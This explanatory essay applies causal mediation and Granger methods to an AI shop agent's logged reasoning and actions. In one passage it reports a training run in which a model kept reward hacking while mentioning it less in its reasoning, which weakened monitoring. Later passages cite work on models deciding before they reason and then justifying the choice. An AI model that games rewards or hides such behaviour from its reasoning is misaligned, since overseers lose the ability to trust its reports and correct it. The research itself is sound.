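If an analyst can't determine δ from the log, they can run a sensitivity analysis, which means trying several values of δ and seeing how much the conclusion changes. The table uses the first numerical example, in which the true δ is 0.5. Every row fits the same log equally well.

| Assumed δ | Estimated B | Estimated σ₂ | Indirect effect AB | Direct effect C |
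|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.73 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.756 | 0 | 2.65 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the alert lowers the order directly but raises it through the forecast. The second row describes a causal chain, the third a full connection, and the last a common-cause structure.

The analysis is most useful when outside evidence limits δ. The last row gives the value of δ at which the indirect effect vanishes. This value equals the correlation between the unexplained parts of the forecast and the order, here 2/√7, or about 0.756. If the analyst has good reason to think that confounding is weaker than this and doesn't act in the opposite direction, some positive indirect effect remains. If a hidden assessment could plausibly drive most of both variables, the analysis leaves the indirect effect largely uncertain.

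Zhao and Luo run such an analysis on a simulated series with a true δ of 0.5. The estimate that assumes no confounding falls outside the confidence interval computed with the correct δ. An earlier paper, *Estimating Causal Mediation Effects under Correlated Errors* (Zhao and Luo, 2014), reports that a moderate change in δ reversed the conclusion in real brain data. The confidence interval for any single δ doesn't reflect uncertainty about δ itself, so a narrow interval can be falsely reassuring.

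### Estimating delta from many units

GMA estimates δ by pooling data from several units. Suppose a chain has many shops, each with its own agent and log. Shop i has effects Aᵢ, Bᵢ and Cᵢ, which are normally distributed around the chain's averages. The analyst picks a trial value of δ, estimates each shop's effects and calculates how well a normal distribution fits those estimates. A computer repeats this for other values and keeps the δ with the best fit.

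Each shop's own likelihood is still the same for every δ. All the information about δ therefore comes from the way the estimated effects vary between shops. Three shops with k = 1 show how this can work:

| Shop | A | True C | C estimated with δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Because the estimate is C − kA, shops with a larger A appear to have a smaller direct effect. The slope across the shops is −k, here −1. If the true direct effects are unrelated to A, the slope must come from confounding, so the analyst can get k from it and calculate δ. With σ₁ = 1 and an apparent σ₂ of 1.73, δ is 0.5, which is the correct value.

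Theorem 3 states that this kind of estimate converges on the true δ as the number of units and the length of the series grow. It requires assumptions A1 to A6, stationary errors and a treatment with finite variance. Its proof relies on the 2014 paper, where Zhao and Luo impose further conditions:

- The effects A, B and C vary independently of one another between units.
- A differs between units. If every shop had the same A, there would be no slope to measure.
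- When the analyst doesn't know how much the effects vary, the ratio σ₂/σ₁ must be almost the same in every unit. The GMA paper prints the fraction in this condition upside down, but the 2014 proof makes the intended meaning clear.

The method can estimate δ mainly because it assumes that A and C are independent. If the analyst allows them to be correlated and the ratio σ₂/σ₁ is the same in every shop, every δ again fits the collection of shops equally well. The slope could then reflect a real difference between shops just as easily as confounding.

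Such a difference could arise if some agents put most of what they learn from the alert into the forecast and then rely on the forecast, while others barely change the forecast and respond to the alert directly. Suppose the last column of the table shows the true direct effects, there is no confounding, and B is 1 in every shop. On average, the alert then acts entirely through the forecast, with an indirect effect of 0.5. GMA would treat the slope as confounding with k = 1, subtract 1 from B, and report an indirect effect of 0 and a direct effect of 0.5. This would make a real mediator look irrelevant, the reverse of the error that comes from ignoring confounding.

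A better estimate of δ requires more shops, not just longer logs from the same ones. Each shop supplies only one point on the line, and true differences in direct effects scatter the points however long the logs are. With 50 shops in which A and C vary by the same amount, the standard error of the slope stays at about 1/√50, or 0.14, even with unlimited turns. The number of shops therefore matters more than it does under the theorem, where the error in δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√(NT), with N the number of units (here, shops) and T the number of turns in the shortest series.

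### Why a constant delta is a strong assumption

A6 requires the correlation between the new errors, δ, to be the same in every shop, though the effects may differ. Suppose a hidden assessment of demand adds equally to the forecast and the order, and each also has independent noise with a variance of 1. If the assessment's variance is 1, δ is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. In a shop where demand changes more and the assessment's variance is 3, δ is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A chain with both kinds of shop violates A6, even though its agents all work in the same way.

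The method can't estimate a separate δ for each shop because any δ fits a shop's log equally well. An analyst could therefore choose the values to give B almost any size. Zhao and Luo consider a sensitivity analysis with a different δ for each unit, but reject it as unrealistic for large samples because there would be too many values to vary.

When each unit has several sessions, the 2014 paper suggests estimating δ separately for each session across all units and comparing the results. This partial check could show that confounding changes between sessions, but not that it differs between units, because each session's estimate still assumes a single δ for all units.

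### What the simulations show

Zhao and Luo first simulated single series of 100 time points, with a random treatment in each and a true δ of 0.5, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. When the mediator had no effect on the outcome, GMA with δ assumed to be 0 estimated an average indirect effect of 0.502 and a direct effect of 0, as the formula predicts. The indirect effect was falsely statistically significant in 89% of these runs, compared with 4% when GMA used the correct δ.

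Confounding can also hide a real mediator. In another simulation, B was −1 (the paper's text gives 1, but its reported indirect effect of −0.5 implies −1). Adding k = 1 to B gives zero, and the version that assumes no confounding estimated an average indirect effect of 0.002. It detected the effect in 2% of runs, compared with 89% for the version that had the correct δ.

These simulations also show what the autoregression and δ each contribute. Zhao and Luo tested a method that knew the correct δ but treated all time points as independent. Its average estimate of the indirect effect was almost as accurate, at −0.507 instead of −0.496. But it overestimated the random variation and detected the effect in only 69% of the runs. Modelling the past made the test more sensitive, but only the correct δ removed the bias from confounding. Adding lags to a mediation model therefore doesn't correct for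 a hidden cause that acts within the turn.

For the pooled method, they simulated 50 units with about 100 time points each and varied the true δ. GMA estimated the indirect effect with little bias throughout. The Baron-Kenny method, a standard regression approach to mediation, and a multilevel version of it both assume no confounding, and their errors grew as δ moved away from zero. With larger samples, up to 5,000 units with 5,000 time points each, GMA's estimates converged on the true values.

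All these units had the same δ and the same ratio σ₂/σ₁, and their effects varied independently. The simulations therefore show that the method works when its conditions hold, but not how large its errors are when confounding differs between units or when direct and indirect effects are related.

### The brain-imaging study

The real data came from 121 healthy people who each completed 128 trials in about six minutes. They had to press a button in 96 trials, and in the other 32 a tone signaled them to hold back. A scanner recorded 184 images per person, one every two seconds, using blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. The mediator was activity in the presupplementary motor area (preSMA), which helps inhibit movements, and the outcome was activity in the primary motor cortex (M1), which carries them out.

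Zhao and Luo used two lags because estimates for a third were close to zero. They also spread each stimulus over several images to match the slow response of blood flow. This makes neighbouring values of the treatment series depend on each other, although they treat these values as independent in the proofs in their supplement.

| Method | δ | Direct effect C | Indirect effect AB | 95% interval for AB |
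|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMA, joint fit | −0.370 | −1.729 | −0.623 | −1.239 to 0.033 |
| GMA, two-stage fit | −0.343 | −1.722 | −0.604 | −1.234 to 0.055 |
| 2014 method, no time dependence | −0.762 | −2.310 | −0.391 | −1.271 to 0.465 |
| Multilevel regression, δ = 0 | – | −2.513 | −0.140 | −0.467 to 0.196 |
| Baron-Kenny, δ = 0 | – | −2.583 | −0.146 | −0.467 to 0.211 |

The stop signal reduced activity in M1. In GMA's joint fit, about 26% of the total effect passed through preSMA, compared with about 5% in the analyses that assumed no confounding. Zhao and Luo conclude that preSMA plays a much larger role than other methods suggest. But every interval for the indirect effect includes zero, so the study doesn't firmly establish that an indirect effect exists.

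The estimated δ was clearly negative, which the researchers interpret as evidence of unmeasured confounding. That interpretation depends on the conditions for pooling being met. If people whose preSMA responds strongly to the signal also have a different direct effect from other people, the method could estimate a nonzero δ even without confounding.

Their 2014 study of a similar task is another reason for caution. It examined the same pathway in 96 people over four sessions, using one activity estimate per trial instead of the full time series. In the main analysis, Zhao and Luo found a positive indirect effect of 0.293 (interval 0.237 to 0.350), meaning that the signal to stop increased activity in the motor cortex through preSMA, while the direct effect reduced it. In the 2017 study, both estimates were negative. The tasks and measurements differed, so the results don't strictly contradict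 each other, but the estimates of the pathway's effect are inconsistent.

The 2014 estimates also depended on the fitting procedure. Three versions of the method, applied to the same data, gave estimates of −0.127, −0.465 and −0.652 for δ, and 0.166, 0.293 and 0.406 for the indirect effect. The signs matched, but the largest indirect effect was more than twice the smallest. Correcting for head movement, a known source of confounding, changed the middle estimate of the indirect effect only from 0.293 to 0.260. This suggests that the method had already accounted for much of that confounder's influence, but it doesn't show whether the method accounted for unknown confounders. Zhao and Luo cite a brain-stimulation experiment as confirmation that the pathway exists, but they don't compare the size of their estimate with the result of an intervention.

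GMA also estimates how the two regions influence each other over time. In the 2017 study, unexplained activity in M1 predicted activity in preSMA one image later, with a weight of 0.100 and an interval from 0.072 to 0.132. Two images later, the weight was about −0.077. Zhao and Luo describe this as feedback from the outcome region to the mediator region. In the shop, an unexpectedly large order would similarly change the next forecast.

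The evidence for feedback is statistically stronger than that for mediation, but it comes from the autoregressive part of the model. An ordinary VAR, which has the same limits as any Granger analysis, produced nearly identical weights of 0.100 and −0.074. Brain scans add further difficulties. Wen, Rangarajan and Ding (2013), in *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?*, list slow sampling, noise and regional differences in how quickly blood flow responds. If blood flow responds sooner in M1 than in preSMA, M1 can appear to lead even when its neurons do not.

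## What fails when the agent adapts?

Zhao and Luo found feedback from the outcome to the mediator in their brain data, and such feedback is routine when an agent runs a shop. The agent's order changes the stock, and the agent reads the new stock count the next morning before writing its next forecast. One turn's treatment can therefore affect another turn's outcome, which violates SUTVA. Having different versions of a treatment also violates SUTVA, and "change the forecast" can describe many edits.

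### Effects that outlast a turn

Monday's forecast can affect Tuesday's order through stock, but also by staying in the agent's context. Some agents also save notes that later runs can read, so an effect can persist after a run has ended.

Saved notes can bias the results of an experiment as well as an analysis of logs. Suppose an experimenter runs the agent with the alert, resets the stock, and runs it again without the alert. In the first run, the agent orders 150 units and saves a note that demand is rising. In the second run, it reads the note and orders 130 units instead of 110. The alert's measured effect is then 150 − 130 = 20 units, half the true effect of 40. To avoid this, the experimenter has to restore the agent's memory along with the prefix.

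A chain of shops has a similar problem if its agents share their notes. An alert in one shop can then change orders in the others, so the shops are no longer the separate units that GMA needs to estimate δ.

### Many edits under one name

Suppose an agent originally ordered 150 units, and an experimenter lowers the forecast from 140 to 100 but leaves the alert in the prefix. If the experimenter changes only the digits, the agent notices the conflict with the alert and orders 130, an effect of −20. If the experimenter also adds a sentence explaining why demand looks weak, the agent orders 110, an effect of −40. If the experimenter uses each edit half the time, the estimated effect will be −30, which is not the effect of either edit.

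Carlson and Shephard rule this out with a consistency condition, which requires the observed outcome to equal the potential outcome for the observed assignment. They describe this as the "no hidden treatments" part of SUTVA. An experimenter can meet the condition by defining the treatment as one exact text, or as a stated rule for choosing a text at random. The result then applies to that text or rule, not to lower forecasts in general.

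Logs have the same problem when an analyst reduces each forecast to a number. "140, confirmed by the supplier" and "140, a rough guess" both become 140, although the agent may rely on one more than the other. If guesses become more common over the year, the estimated effect of the forecast will change even though the agent responds to each wording as before.

### One potential order for each history

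When earlier turns affect later ones, each potential outcome depends on the whole history of forecasts up to that turn. Let R₂(m₁, m₂) be Tuesday's order if the forecast was m₁ on Monday and m₂ on Tuesday. If each forecast can only be 100 or 140, Tuesday has four potential orders. The tenth turn has 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the log records only one of them.

Carlson and Shephard limit the possibilities by assuming non-anticipation, which means that future assignments don't affect earlier outcomes. Monday's order may depend on Monday's forecast but not on Tuesday's. The assumption can fail if the analyst dates a treatment incorrectly. If the shop announces Tuesday's alert in a calendar that the agent reads on Monday, Monday's order may respond to an alert that the log dates to Tuesday. The analyst should date the treatment to when the agent learns of it.

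The effect of a change on a later turn also depends on what happens in between. Carlson and Shephard distinguish a total effect, in which later assignments respond to the change, from a direct effect, in which they stay as they were. In mediation analysis, a "direct effect" instead means one that bypasses the forecast.

Two days in the shop show how much the distinction matters. Suppose the agent follows these rules:

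- The order equals the forecast plus 10, minus any leftover stock.
- Customers buy 110 units on Monday, and half of any surplus spoils overnight.
- Tuesday's forecast moves by 0.75 units for each unit of change in Monday's, because the agent rereads its earlier reasoning.

| Monday's forecast | Monday's order | Leftover stock | Tuesday's forecast | Tuesday's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 0 | 100 | 110 |
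| 140 | 150 | 20 | 130 | 120 |
| 140 | 150 | 20 | 100 (held fixed) | 90 |

Raising Monday's forecast by 40 units has a total effect of +10 on Tuesday's order, because it also raises Tuesday's forecast, and this outweighs the effect of the leftover stock. The direct effect is −20, because Tuesday's forecast is held fixed and only the leftover stock changes the order. Someone who corrects Monday's forecast and then leaves the agent alone needs the total effect, but if they also plan to supply Tuesday's forecast, they need the direct effect.

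A regression can return either number, or neither. Suppose an analyst has logs of many such pairs of days, all with a surplus on the first day, and each forecast and order also varies slightly at random.

| Variables used to predict Tuesday's order | Coefficient on Monday's forecast |
|---|---|
| Monday's forecast | 0.25 |
| Monday's forecast and Tuesday's forecast | −0.50 |
| Monday's forecast and Monday's order | 0.75 |

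The first coefficient gives the total effect (0.25 × 40 = 10) and the second gives the direct effect (−0.5 × 40 = −20). The third matches the standard Granger regression, which includes the order's own past. Monday's forecast affects leftover stock only through Monday's order, so including that order removes the effect of the stock and makes the total effect look three times as large as it is. Carlson and Shephard's theorem avoids this error by holding constant only what happened before the agent wrote Monday's forecast.

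### What GMA still requires

GMA replaces SUTVA with a weaker assumption, A1, that the rule for assigning alerts stays the same. A1 doesn't restrict how the agent behaves, but A2 does, by requiring GMA's linear equations to be correct and to have the same coefficients in every turn. Suppose the agent follows its forecast when the shelves are empty (B = 1) and ignores it when they are full (B = 0). If each happens half the time and the forecasts vary equally in both, GMA will estimate B at about 0.5 even with the correct δ, although B isn't 0.5 on any morning. If the agent gradually learns from its notes to ignore false alerts, A may also fall from 40 to 0, and a single estimate of A won't show the decline.

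GMA also cannot represent the carryover in the two-day example. An alert that raises Monday's forecast by 40 units raises Tuesday's order by 10, but in GMA's equations an alert's effects on later turns always cancel out. A coin toss decides the alerts, so the analyst can check for carryover by comparing average orders on mornings after an alert with those on other mornings. A clear difference would mean that GMA's equations do not fit the agent.

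### A model in which effects persist

Luo, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Multivariate Dynamic Mediation Analysis under a Reinforcement Learning Framework*, propose a model that allows such effects, which they call a Markov mediation process. (Its first author, Lan Luo, is not Zhao's co-author, Xi Luo.) With one mediator, and with each series measured from its average without alerts, the equations are:

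- M(t) = A·Z(t) + g₁M(t−1) + g₂R(t−1) + noise
- R(t) = C·Z(t) + B·M(t) + g₃M(t−1) + g₄R(t−1) + noise

These equations resemble GMA's rewritten equations but omit yesterday's alert, Z(t−1). In GMA, that term cancels the alert's lasting effect. Without it, an alert that changes Monday's forecast or order can also change Tuesday's. The two-day shop fits these equations with A = 40, B = 1, C = 0, g₁ = 0.75, g₄ = −0.5 and the other two coefficients set to zero.

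"Markov" means that, given today's alert, the past affects today only through yesterday's forecast and order. The model also assumes that the alerts are random and that there are no unmeasured confounders. The paper justifies the second assumption by citing the random treatment, but randomizing the alerts doesn't randomize the forecast. Unlike GMA, the model therefore represents lasting effects of treatment, but it leaves out the confounding that GMA includes.

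Luo and colleagues split a mediator's effect in each turn into an immediate part, which comes from that turn's treatment, and a delayed part, which carries over from earlier turns. With alerts on both days, the forecasts are 140 and 170, and Tuesday's order is 170 + 10 − 20 = 160, compared with 110 when there are no alerts. All 50 extra units pass through the forecasts, because fixing the forecasts on both days would remove the alerts' effect. Tuesday's alert alone accounts for 40 units, which is the immediate effect, and the other 10 are the delayed effect.

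Ignoring carryover can cause an error that more data won't correct. In the paper's simulations of long series with three mediators, a method that treated time points as independent overestimated the first mediator's effect by about 0.37. The error was the same with 20 subjects and 100 time points as with 100 subjects and 500 time points, and none of the method's 95% intervals contained the true value. The intervals from the Markov mediation process contained the true values of the three effects in 91% to 96% of runs.

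The researchers also analysed a trial with 1,196 first-year doctors in the United States. Each week for 26 weeks, the trial randomised whether each doctor received phone prompts, such as reminders to take a walk or get more sleep. The potential mediators were step count, sleep, resting heart rate and heart rate variability, and the outcome was mood. Delayed effects were generally larger than immediate ones, although most were not statistically significant. The clearest delayed effect came around week 10, when earlier prompts appeared to lower mood by raising resting heart rate.

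Granger causality and mediation can also disagree even without hidden causes. In one of the paper's examples, the mediator affects the outcome in every turn, but the treatment never affects the mediator. In the shop, the agent would base its orders on the forecast but ignore the alert when writing the forecast. The forecast would Granger-cause the order, but none of the alert's effect would pass through the forecast. Editing the forecast would still change the order, so a mediation effect of zero doesn't mean that the reasoning is irrelevant.

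A chain of two mediators can produce the opposite result. Suppose Monday's alert changes a note about competitors, the note changes Tuesday's forecast, and the forecast determines Tuesday's order. The note carries part of the alert's effect, but it doesn't Granger-cause the order once the regression includes Tuesday's forecast.

### Confounders that the treatment changes

Suppose the agent now reads the stock count before writing Tuesday's forecast. The count influences both the forecast and Tuesday's order, so it confounds the relation between them. Monday's alert also changes the count by increasing Monday's order. Leaving the count out of the analysis biases the estimate of the forecast's effect, but holding it constant excludes the part of the alert's effect that passes through the stock.

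Methods that model each stage separately can handle this when estimating total effects and controlled direct effects. Natural effects are harder to estimate because they combine an order placed with the alert and a forecast written without it. The order depends on the stock that the alert produced, while the forecast depends on the stock there would have been without the alert, and only one of these stock levels occurs on any given Tuesday.

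For example, suppose the shelves are either empty or full each Tuesday. The agent writes a high forecast if they are empty and a low one if they are full. It orders 40 extra units only if the shelves are empty and the forecast is high. Without Monday's alert, the shelves are empty on 75 of 100 Tuesdays, so the average extra order is 30 units. With the alert, they are empty on 50 of 100, so the average is 20 units. The alert's total effect is −10 units.

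To find the natural direct effect, we switch on the alert but keep the forecasts from the Tuesdays without it. The agent then orders extra stock only on Tuesdays when the shelves are empty with the alert and would also have been empty without it. There are at least two possibilities:

- All 50 Tuesdays with empty shelves would also have had empty shelves without the alert. The average extra order is 20 units, and the direct effect is 20 − 30 = −10.
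- Only 25 of them would have. On the other 25, the alert led to a larger display that attracted customers and emptied shelves that would have been full. The average extra order is 10 units, and the direct effect is 10 − 30 = −20.

Both possibilities produce the same logs and, because each Tuesday happens only once, the same averages in any experiment that sets the alert and the forecast. An experimenter would need a fully simulated shop to replay the same Tuesday with and without the alert while keeping the customers and all other random events the same. Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming linear equations without interactions, which make the natural direct effect equal to the controlled one. But the rule in this example has an interaction, because a high forecast matters only when the shelves are empty.

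Interventional effects are an alternative. The experimenter gives each Tuesday a forecast drawn at random from all those the agent writes without an alert, rather than the one that Tuesday would have had without the alert. In the example, the drawn forecast is high 75% of the time, whatever the state of the shelves. The average extra order is 0.50 × 0.75 × 40 = 15 units with the alert and 0.75 × 0.75 × 40 = 22.5 without it, so the interventional direct effect is −7.5. For the indirect effect, the experimenter leaves the alert on and draws instead from the forecasts written with it, which are high half the time. The average falls from 15 to 0.50 × 0.50 × 40 = 10, so the interventional indirect effect is −5.

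Researchers can measure these effects in an experiment without knowing which Tuesdays would have had empty shelves. They can also estimate the effects from logs that record every confounder and contain each kind of forecast at each stock level. But the two effects add up to −12.5, not the total effect of −10, because a random draw breaks the link between the forecast and the shelves.

An interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even when no mediation occurs. Suppose half the agents in a chain of shops raise their forecasts by 40 units after an alert but ignore them when ordering. The other agents follow their forecasts but never change them after an alert. The alert does not act through the forecast in any shop. But if an experimenter draws forecasts from the whole chain, the agents that follow their forecasts receive one that is 40 units higher half the time, and the average order across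 the chain rises by 10 units. Drawing forecasts separately for each kind of agent would correct this, if someone has recorded which kind each shop uses. Interventional effects therefore show what would happen if the distribution of forecasts shifted, but not whether a particular alert acted through a particular forecast.

### Following a policy and changing it

So far, the agent has adapted while following the same policy. A policy is the rule, which may involve chance, by which an agent turns its context into reasoning and actions. An agent that orders less when the shelves are full, or responds to a new note in its memory, is applying the same policy to a different input. A model can represent this kind of adaptation if it includes the relevant history and describes the policy correctly.

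Retraining can change the agent's policy. Carlson and Shephard assume that the functions producing assignments and outcomes stay the same when an assignment changes. They relate this assumption to the Lucas critique, economist Robert Lucas's warning that a relationship estimated under one government policy may not hold under another because people adjust to the new one.

Suppose an agent's order always equals its forecast plus 10, and editing the forecast changes the order. The shop wants smaller orders, so it retrains the agent with a penalty for writing high forecasts. The agent could learn to write 100 instead of 140 and still order 150. The earlier estimate was correct for edits under the old policy, but it didn't predict the effect of training the agent to write lower forecasts.

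A training run at Google shows that this can happen. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading to get a better score) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training. But features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

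If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were about 126 at the end. Hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46, while those it did mention fell from 89 to about 80. Someone who counted only the hacks it mentioned would have seen a small improvement while the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. The quoted passage doesn't make the same comparison for the rise in hacking, which may have had other causes. The experiment was also small and not part of any production model. It doesn't rule out that the written reasoning influenced the hacks before training, since training may have moved some of that reasoning from the text into the network's internal computation.

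The link between reasoning and action may also change even when training does not penalize the reasoning text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, can increase the model's control over its written reasoning, as can training on model-generated data. Better next-word prediction in the base model and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, and neither directly measures whether a reasoning step causes an action. But a model that depends less on its written reasoning and controls it better may connect reasoning to action differently from its predecessor, so an analyst should log the model version and estimate effects separately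 for each one.

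## Do logged reasoning traces meet the conditions for a causal reading?

Within a single model version, an agent has one advantage over a brain or an economy for causal analysis, because some of the variation in its reasoning comes from a random number generator. A language model calculates the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling program then draws one. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as a causal model in which each token depends on the text so far and on noise that the sampler draws independently each time.

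### Sampling from a prefix as an experiment

For a prediction to give a causal effect, Carlson and Shephard require the forecast to be independent of the potential orders, given the recorded history. They prove that this condition holds when the forecast depends only on the history and on noise unrelated to whatever else affects the order. Their paper doesn't discuss AI, but sampled text appears to meet the condition. Once the history includes the exact prefix, only the sampler's random numbers can change the forecast, and these are unrelated to demand or stock.

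Restoring the same prefix also holds the network's hidden assessment of demand constant, because the network computes that assessment from the prefix. Suppose an experimenter restores one prefix a hundred times, and the agent writes a forecast of 130 in half the runs and 150 in the other half. If its orders average 140 after the lower forecast and 160 after the higher one, the difference in forecasts raised the average order by 20 units. If they average 150 after both, the difference had no effect on the average order. Repeated sampling from one prefix is therefore a randomised experiment, although its result applies only to that prefix.

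The prefix has to end immediately before the step under study. If the experimenter restarts the agent at the beginning of the turn, the agent may write in some runs that the supplier is unreliable. That sentence could change both the forecast and the order, in which case sampling would have introduced a new confounder.

The experimenter should also compare the new runs with one another, not with the original run. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows why with a simulated chain of four steps. The first step is a coin toss that has no influence on the outcome, and the second is a random retrieval that largely determines it. In the original run, the outcome is 1. Redrawing either step and rerunning the later steps gives an average outcome of 0.5, so both steps appear to have an effect of −0.5. The coin toss appears to have an effect because redrawing it also redraws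 the retrieval. Comparing the new runs with one another avoids this error, because the outcome averages 0.95 after one retrieval and 0.05 after the other, but 0.5 after either result of the coin toss.

### Where the experiment stops working

Under deterministic decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, so every run from a prefix contains the same forecast. Redrawing the forecast then shows no effect, even if the order depends heavily on it. Mahale calls this result "the absence of a measurement". The problem is almost as bad when the model nearly always writes the same forecast. If it writes 140 in 99% of runs, only about ten runs in a thousand will contain a different forecast.

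A model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to make it deterministic. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, because the calculations varied slightly with the server's load. This variation can't replace sampling, because nobody randomised the load and the same small numerical differences could affect both the forecast and the order.

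Sampling also randomises a whole piece of text, not just the feature an analyst measures. Suppose the agent writes either "Demand looks strong, so I forecast 150" or "Demand looks weak, so I forecast 130". The agent's order may depend on the number, the adjective or both, and the experiment measures only their combined effect. Restarting the agent just before the digits would isolate the number, but the adjective has probably already determined it, leaving little variation to study.

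A feature can also mean different things in different contexts. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) imagine a text game in which "action 2" means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another. They therefore classify an action by both its text and its context. In the shop, a forecast of 140 could be high for a quiet Monday but low for the day before a holiday.

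### What an ordinary log analysis loses

In an ordinary log, nearly every prefix occurs only once because the date, stock count and earlier conversation change each morning. Analysts can't compare two forecasts from the same prefix, so they usually replace the prefix with a few numbers, such as the alert, the last forecast and the last order. Anything else in the prefix that affects both the forecast and the order becomes an unmeasured confounder.

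Suppose half the prefixes contain a supplier's remark that raises both the forecast and the order by 20 units. The sampler also moves each forecast up or down by 5 units, which has no effect on the order. The remark then accounts for 80% of the forecast's variance, and a regression that omits it predicts that the order rises by 0.8 units for each extra unit of forecast. Repeated sampling from any single prefix would correctly show an effect of zero.

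A log could preserve the randomisation if it also recorded how probable each forecast was when the agent wrote it. The analyst could then weight each turn by the inverse of that probability, so that a forecast with a one in four chance counts four times. This standard method works without matching prefixes, provided every forecast being compared had some chance of appearing after every prefix. However, a few very improbable forecasts can dominate the estimate.

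### Evidence that models decide early

Leaving out most of the prefix is especially risky if the prefix settles the action before the agent starts to reason. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. They had a model write a full reasoning trace, then cut the trace off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. They also collected an answer with no reasoning. These provisional answers show when the final answer first appears and whether it persists.

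Their tasks included multiple-choice questions, numeric problems, writing a search query and selecting a tool. Brief reversals were common, so they also produced a smoothed series, in which a new answer counts only after it has lasted several sentences. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

| Task | Traces with no lasting change of answer | Changes per trace, raw | Changes per trace, smoothed |
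|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Numeric answer | 23.5% | 7.15 | 1.64 |
| Search query | 63.0% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Tool selection | 98.8% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Across all tasks, the model's answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Reasoning usually changed the answer on numeric problems but almost never changed the choice in tool selection, the task most like an agent's action. The model can also settle on an answer early when the question is hard. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, 49% of traces showed no lasting change, although only about 5% of the answers were correct.

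Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models. The models often moved from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Later steps did not change the probability of the final answer.

These results are consistent with a common cause, in which something in the prefix leads the model to an answer that shapes both the trace and the action. But Datta and colleagues shortened the reasoning without replacing it. A model that could reach an answer without reasoning could still follow a trace that pointed to a different one. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), replacing an agent's reasoning with reasoning written for a different situation changed which file the agent moved.

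Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, intervened on the possible common cause. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would call a tool. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe already separated the two outcomes well. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case with a tool call above one without, exceeded 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks.

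The researchers then steered the models by adding the average difference between the two groups' activations. This reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, while a vector from an unrelated task reversed none. In one example, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music, but with steering, its reasoning ended in a decision to set the volume to 100. According to language models used as judges, the reasoning often justified a reversed decision instead of arguing against it.

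This shows that an internal state can change both the reasoning and the action, but not that the action bypasses the reasoning. The steering continued while the model wrote its trace, so the altered text may have carried part of the effect. On one benchmark, the strongest steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62% of cases where it otherwise wouldn't have, but in only 29% when it answered without reasoning, which suggests that the text did contribute. Steering also doesn't always work. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports some success in decoding one reasoning model's final answer in advance, but little success in changing it.

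### Turning text into a series

Granger tests and GMA need numbers, and each way of producing them from text can introduce errors. Labels are the simplest option, but the table above shows how noisy they can be. On multiple-choice questions, smoothing removed about five in six of the recorded changes. Smoothing also delays the changes that remain. If a new answer has to last for k sentences to count, the smoothed series records it k − 1 sentences late, so a method that relies on which series changed first could get the order wrong.

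Another option is to have a person or a language model score each step, for example for how strongly it predicts high demand. As noted earlier, independent scoring errors with the same variance as the true values halve the estimated effect. Carlson and Shephard's formula also allows for a difference in scale. If the score rises by s points for each unit of the true forecast, then

estimated effect = true effect × s·Var(forecast) ÷ [s²·Var(forecast) + Var(error)]

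With s = 0.5 and no error, the estimate is twice the true effect because each point on the score represents two units of forecast. An analyst who doesn't know the scale can't tell how much the errors have weakened the estimate.

Scoring errors also make a mediation analysis assign part of the effect to the wrong path. Suppose the shop's agent is a causal chain, so all 40 units of the alert's effect pass through the forecast. If the scoring errors vary as much as the forecasts do among mornings with the same alert, an ordinary regression will attribute 20 units to the forecast and 20 to a direct effect. In GMA, such errors produce a negative δ even without a confounder, because they raise the measured forecast without raising the order. An analyst might then mistake the scoring errors for a confounder.

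The grader's errors may also depend on the agent's action. A grader who sees that the agent ordered 150 units may rate a vague forecast as confident, which would make the forecast look more influential than it was. Hiding the action from the grader prevents this.

Embeddings, which represent a text as a long list of numbers, retain more detail than a single score. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, treated a model's internal states at the end of each sentence as a time series. They collected about 40,000 transitions between sentences from 9,800 traces. To make the data manageable, they reduced each state from thousands of dimensions to 40, which kept only about half of the variance. The analysis therefore leaves out any confounders in the other half.

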